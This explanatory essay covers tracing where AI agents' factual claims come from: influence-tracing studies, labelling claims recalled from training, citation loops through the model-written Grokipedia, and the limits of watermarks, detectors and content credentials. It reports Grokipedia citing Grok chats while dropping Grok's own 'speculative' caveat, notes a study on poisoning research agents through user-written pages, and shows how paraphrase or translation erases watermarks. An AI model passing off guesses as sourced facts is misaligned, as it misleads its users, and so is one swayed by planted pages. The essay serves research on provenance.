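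Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied their version, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ignores the model entirely, on 5,415 facts:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the fact's probability after one more training step on a passage |
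|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to state it. These passages can be very different. The model correctly stated that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing from the name. Chang and colleagues found that influence and factual support aligned more closely in larger models, but not fully.

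In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such scores by training small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, on average at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts in one collection of texts, and at most 26% did so in Wikipedia. With one of the three methods, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part. Running all the experiments once would take about 730 hours of GPU time, even though the models were no larger than GPT-2 medium.

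The retraining also suggests that a recalled fact may have no single source. The model trained on Wikipedia got roughly 660 of 3,221 facts right that the text covered well. The model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of those right. The questions were multiple choice and the filter may have missed some sentences, so some of the 400 were probably lucky guesses or facts still stated in the training text. But a model can also infer a likely answer from many texts that never state it.

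Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, and their figures may not apply to large ones. They cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the 500 most influential documents included any that supported the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. Both approaches also need the full training data, which most developers of commercial models keep private. Someone whose agent runs on such a model can't trace a recalled claim, although the provider could. Even a successful trace yields only matching text or an estimate of influence. It can't show why the model believes the claim as a saved page can show what a sub-agent read.

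### How to mark a recalled claim

A record should show when a chain ends in a model's memory. For the remark about the sector average, it could give the basis as "recalled from training", followed by the model's version, its training cutoff and the time of the answer. The agent's own statement about the basis isn't reliable enough, since a model can't look up where it learned something. The runtime should apply this label by default to any factual claim that has no confirmed passage or calculation behind it.

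The label also has to stay with a claim when an agent stores it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives every item in an agent's memory a type. A statement from the model's training is a "model prior", which can become a hypothesis but never an observation or a report from a named party. The same limit applies to anything that depends on a model prior, so an agent can't give a guess a stronger type by saving it, summarising it and reading it back.

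He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they had written themselves. The rules blocked all 19 statements that lacked proper support and let through all five that had it, while a simpler check of source labels blocked only one of the 19. The test did not involve a language model. The system covers only statements about the agent, its user and people they know, such as "You asked me to share this information publicly", so applying it to the company's electricity use extends their idea.

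### When a later search gives real support

An agent can try to support a recalled claim by searching for a source. The calculation for the reviewer shows when this helps. Suppose the agent searches for "14.2 GWh" together with the company's name and accepts any page that seems to fit. If it would find such a page for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, finding one raises the probability that the claim is true from 70% to only 72%. Many of the citations that agents add after writing an answer provide similarly little evidence.

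In a better search, the runtime gives a fresh agent only the question "How much electricity did the company use in 2025?", without the claimed figure, and records every page it opens. If this search would return the same figure for 60% of true claims and 2% of false ones, a match raises the probability that the claim is true from 70% to about 99%. The percentages are invented, but the gap between 60% and 2% is realistic, because a wrong figure is unlikely to turn up by chance. The search must also be able to count against the claim. If it returns 17.6 GWh, or a figure for owned sites only, the lead agent must change the sentence instead of searching again until something agrees.

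The match between the recalled figure and the page that the search found is weaker evidence if the model learned the figure from that page. He and Yu count two items as independent only if each leads back to at least one accepted source. A recalled claim doesn't lead back to any, so it can't count as independent support for the page. The profile should rest on the page alone, and the simplest way to ensure this is to discard the recalled sentence and write a new one from the passage. The record can then show that the new sentence was actually derived from the page, as well as supported by it. The sentence is still only as reliable as the page, which a language model may also have written.

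## When the cited document was written by a model

Developers can label the "energy_expert" tool as a generator because they know it runs a language model. But the runtime usually can't determine who or what wrote a web page. Suppose a user asks for the company's total electricity use, and the search sub-agent finds this sentence in an online encyclopedia: "Including rented warehouses, the company used 16.8 GWh of electricity in 2025." A language model wrote the article and guessed the figure.

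Even if every step after the model writes the page goes well, the chain still ends in the model's unsupported statement. The encyclopedia's server signs a receipt for the page, the runtime saves a copy, and the agents pass the sentence on word for word. The cited page opens and supports the claim. Romanchuk and Bondar's classes of tool don't reveal the problem either, because fetching a page counts as an observation. But the tool observed only the page, and the receipt proves only that the encyclopedia contained the sentence that day.

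### How a loop forms

The guess can later acquire a source. In this invented sequence, each writer except the first cites something real:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source given for the 16.8 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Model A writes the encyclopedia article | None |
| 20 February | A research agent running model B writes a report on the sector | The encyclopedia |
| 9 March | A journalist uses the report for a magazine article | The sector report |
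| 4 May | Model A revises the encyclopedia article and searches for support | The magazine |

From May, the encyclopedia's sentence cites a magazine with human editors. Model A cannot recognise its own guess unless its runtime kept a record of the January text. Another agent that finds all three documents will see that they agree, but their agreement is no evidence for the figure because they all trace back to one source.

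These links form a circle on a graph with one node per web address. PROV requires one node per version, so on its graph they form a line from the May article through the magazine and the sector report to the January article. Software that looks for circles therefore needs a record of which nodes are versions of the same page. Doyle's truth maintenance program already did not count beliefs that support only each other, but it held all the reasons in one place, whereas here they are split among the encyclopedia, the agent's operator and the magazine.

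### Circular reporting among people

People created such loops long before language models did. In 2008, an American student jokingly added "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati as another name for the animal. Newspapers used the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as the source for it. The web comic xkcd called this process "citogenesis".

Someone had to trace the name back to an unsourced edit, and would have to do the same for the energy figure. The student remembered making the joke and could explain it, but nobody remembers a model's guess that way. Models can also write, search and revise without waiting for a person, so a loop may form without a journalist.

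### Grokipedia's own sources

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is the best-documented real case. xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles, and *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that Grok also assembles the citations. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the site, within three days of the launch.

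They found 1,050 citations to conversations that users of the social network X had with Grok and shared publicly. The encyclopedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, for example, includes the claim that a food contamination scandal had affected public trust in Belgian institutions. The source cited for this claim is a chat in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply described the findings as "some solid, some speculative", but the article omits that warning.

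Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest this may be "LLM auto-citogenesis", in which a model's text on another site becomes a source for the same model or a closely related one. They document a model citing output from its own model family, but they don't show Grok later using the encyclopedia to confirm the chat, which would complete the loop. The claim about public trust may well be true. The 1,050 links are only about 2 in every 100,000 of the site's citations.

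Copying from Wikipedia is probably a more common problem. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of the articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, but some of the others contained copied text too. The entry on an Indian power station has no such notice, yet it contains the same mistake as Wikipedia, "Commissioned on 1996". An agent that consulted both encyclopedias could take them for two independent sources, and the shared mistake would be one of the few signs that they are not.

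Grokipedia also cites weaker sources than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. Sites they rate "generally reliable" account for 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while those they rate "generally unreliable" account for 2.9% and 5.4%. Most citations are to sites not on the list, and Wikipedia would be expected to do well by its own editors' standards. But Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on a separate set of ratings based on the judgments of news experts. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, although this study was done independently.

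### How often other AI systems cite it

In January 2026, the Guardian tested whether ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source. 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source* reports that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answering more than a dozen questions. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, it did so when asked about links between Iran's government and a telecommunications company, and about a historian who testified in a Holocaust denier's libel case, but not when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. The test shows that ChatGPT sometimes cites Grokipedia, but because the Guardian asked few questions and picked the topics, the results can't be used to estimate how often.

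Ahrefs, a company that sells data on websites' visibility in search engines and AI answers, has published two much larger counts. The first reached the public through The Verge, and Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* gives the details. The second comes from Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, which Ahrefs published on 3 March:

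| Count | AI products covered | Citing Grokipedia | Citing Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 13.6 million prompts | ChatGPT | About 263,000 answers | About 2.9 million (English edition) |
| Second, March 2026 | Several, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode | 356,200 citations | 24,914,778 citations |

In the first count, about 1.9% of ChatGPT's answers cited Grokipedia and about 21% cited English Wikipedia. Wikipedia was cited 11 times as often as Grokipedia in the first count and 70 times as often in the second. The second count includes Google's AI products, which supplied most of Wikipedia's citations, so the larger ratio doesn't show that Grokipedia became less cited relative to Wikipedia between the counts.

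Another company, the marketing firm Profound, gives a far lower estimate for ChatGPT. It puts Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations per day, according to Storyboard18. If 1.9% of answers cite Grokipedia once each, the average answer would need roughly 100 to 200 citations for both figures to be right. The two firms must be sampling different questions or counting differently, so neither percentage is a dependable estimate for ordinary users.

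These counts also go out of date quickly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported in February that Grokipedia was losing visibility in Google and ChatGPT, and the same publication reported a further drop in April. Other sites' shares have changed even faster. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) describes data in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within weeks in the summer of 2026, though the firm that collected the data couldn't rule out a fault in its own measurement.

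### Citation and error are different measurements

These counts don't measure how many of the answers were wrong. An answer that cites Grokipedia for a correct date counts the same as one that repeats something made up, and a model may cite the site alongside a better source for the same claim.

Evidence about errors comes from much smaller checks. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in the site's 5,600-word article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He judged only seven of them to be inventions. A second article mixed up his life with that of a baseball player of the same name and had too many errors for him to count. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had none. Adair is unusually well placed to check these articles, but one man's biography can't provide an error rate for millions of pages. PolitiFact, the fact-checking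 site that Adair founded, also found that a source Grokipedia cited for a claim about the singer Feist's father didn't contain the claim.

A page can also be wrong because nobody has updated it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no change in the text of any of them. In August, Grokipedia's page on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. During the pause, an agent that recorded only the date it fetched a page would have given old text a recent date.

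### How much of the web models write

Grokipedia is easy to count because people know that a model writes it, but the figures still depend on the method. It had about 885,000 articles at launch, and DiResta and Robertson put the number at over 6 million in August 2026. Law counted 737,930 pages in March, fewer than the site had at launch, because he included only the pages that Ahrefs' software had found. His estimate that Grokipedia was adding almost 6,000 pages a day may therefore reflect how fast the software found pages.

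No register exists for the rest of the web, so researchers have to run a detector on a sample of pages, and their estimate depends heavily on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 30% of new pages and misses 10% of the model-written ones. The true share of model-written pages is 29% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of the pages that people wrote, but 20% if it wrongly flags 15% of them. A detector tested on last year's models may have different error rates on this year's. Researchers also have to decide how to count a page that a person wrote and a model polished, so two careful surveys of the same web could report very different shares.

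An estimate of new pages is also weak evidence of what agents read. Millions of model-written pages may never appear in a search, but an obscure question can have a model-written page as its only answer. According to Storyboard18, AI systems tend to use Grokipedia for niche or very specific factual queries. The first Ahrefs count included citations to about 95,000 different Grokipedia pages. Those pages averaged fewer than three citations each, so reviewing the most popular articles would catch few of the problems.

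### Whether search systems favour model-written pages

In Law's figures, whether AI systems cite Grokipedia disproportionately often depends on the measure. Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much search traffic as Grokipedia but only 70 times as many AI citations, so Grokipedia received about 23 times as many citations relative to its search traffic. But Wikipedia received about 14 times as many citations per page (6.69, compared with 0.48 for Grokipedia).

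Neither comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the text. Grokipedia's pages were 67 days old on average and Wikipedia's more than nine years, and far fewer other sites linked to Grokipedia. Law also notes that ChatGPT seems reluctant to cite Wikipedia, which would make any rival look favoured. A fair test would give a search system two versions of the same facts, one written by a person and one by a model, with the same length, age and web domain, and record which it ranked higher. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each search system, since ChatGPT and Google's products differ in how they treat Grokipedia.

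An agent can also rely on weak pages even if it doesn't prefer model-written text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents draw on the same few user-written pages for many related questions, so a short addition to one page can sway their reports.

### Content credentials

Some remedies are meant to mark or recognise what a model wrote. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file. A record can include the program that produced the file and any edits to it, and a hash links the record to the content.

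Signed credentials suit photographs, which people usually pass on as whole files. Someone passing on a claim normally copies a few words into another document, and the credential stays with the original. The signature doesn't cover a paraphrase either. A missing credential also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the text, since most human writers don't attach one.

### Why a watermark can't follow a single claim

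A watermark is part of the wording itself, so it can survive copying. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count them. In a text of T words without a watermark, about half should be green. If g words are green, the evidence for a watermark is

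z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose the model chooses green words 65% of the time. A passage of 200 words then has about 130 green ones, which gives z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

- If someone copies only a sentence of 14 words, about 9 are green and z is 1.1. About one in five unmarked sentences would score at least as high.
- If someone rewrites half of the 200 words, about 115 are green and z falls to 2.1. About 1 in 50 unmarked passages would reach that score, which is too many for a check on thousands of pages.
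- If someone translates the passage, they replace every word, and the expected z is 0.

These are idealised calculations, and in some designs each rewritten word also spoils the signal of the next one. A watermark is present only if the model's operator added it, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

### Detectors and labelling laws

A detector relies on the style of the text, so it needs no cooperation from the model's operator. It also has trouble with short passages, and it can misclassify regular, formal human writing as a model's. As with citation checkers, most of its alarms will be false if model-written pages are rare in the sample.

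Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who publishes model-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that a model wrote it. This disclosure duty has a wide exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. The Omnibus of 2026 later amended parts of the Act's timetable.

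| Remedy | After copying one sentence | After a paraphrase | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Watermark | Too short to detect | Weakened or lost | Lost |
| Detector | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Visible label | Kept only if the writer repeats it | The same | The same |
| Link to the original evidence | Kept only if the writer repeats it | The same, and still usable | The same, and still usable |

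None of the first four measures would have stopped the 16.8 GWh figure. A journalist wrote the magazine article, so a detector would have been right to report a human author. Grokipedia's authorship is public, and AI systems cite it anyway. A label is useful only if the software that selects sources takes it into account.

Even a label that always identifies the author correctly doesn't establish whether the text is true. The student who renamed the coati was human, and a model can copy a meter reading correctly. An agent that rejected every model-written page would lose accurate pages and still accept the magazine's error.

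### Forethought's proposal for tracing public claims

The suggestion in the last row of the table is to record where the claim came from instead of who wrote the text. Forethought, a research organisation, includes a tool for this among the five technologies it outlines in *Design Sketches* (2025). Provenance tracing, as the tool is called, would let readers look up the origin of a claim. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* argues that making it easier to see what is trustworthy could lead to conditions that reward honesty.

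For the energy figure, such a tool would show the magazine, the sector report and the January article in order, with no source for the article. A reader would see within seconds what might take a reporter an afternoon to find. The tool could also help with corrections, because a shared graph lets people trace a claim forward to later documents, even when those documents have different owners. If the encyclopedia withdrew the figure, the magazine could get a warning.

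This is only a sketch, and it would share the difficulties of recording links. Few web pages give the source of each sentence, so software would have to infer most links by comparing texts and dates. Two pages that both took the figure from the company's annual report could look as if one had copied the other. A model would probably do much of this matching, and its guesses would need labels too. People who want a false claim to look well supported would also have a reason to plant pages with plausible sources and early dates.

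### Checks that still work

The most useful check is to follow citations until they reach a measurement or an official record. For the 16.8 GWh, this means opening the report the magazine cites, then the source that report cites. A meter reading, an electricity bill or an audited filing would show what the figure is based on. If the citations end at a sentence with no source, the agent should treat the claim as it would a model's recollection, even if many respectable pages repeat it.

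Dates can expose a problem sooner. If the company closed its accounts for 2025 in March, an exact total from 12 January can't come from them. A source published after the claim it supports can't be the claim's origin, although it may confirm the claim independently. For example, the May version of the encyclopedia article cites a magazine from March for a figure that the encyclopedia had already published in January.

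This requires old versions, and the site's own history may not be reliable. DiResta and Robertson found that many past decisions in Grokipedia's log had changed from "accepted" to "rejected" after an apparent mass rewrite in March 2026. In the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits later appeared as rejected, although their text seemed to be in the article. Copies in a public archive are better evidence because xAI can't edit them. However, the earliest copy containing a sentence shows only the latest date it could have been added, and the sentence may have been online for months before the archive saved it.

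An operator can look for loops that involve its own agents. If the runtime keeps everything the agents publish, software can search each new source for their earlier claims. Wording often changes, but an unusual number such as 16.8 GWh usually stays the same through paraphrase and translation. When there is a match, someone should check the source's own citations, because both texts may have used the same record.

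A model-written page can pass all these checks. DiResta and Robertson write that Grokipedia has many thorough, well-structured articles, and Adair found that it was good at locating details in obscure corners of the internet. Suppose Grokipedia's article on the energy company says "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025" and links to the company's page, which contains those words. A checker can then confirm that the article reports its source accurately, without trusting the model that wrote it. The agent should still open and cite the company's page, because the Grokipedia sentence may change in the next revision.
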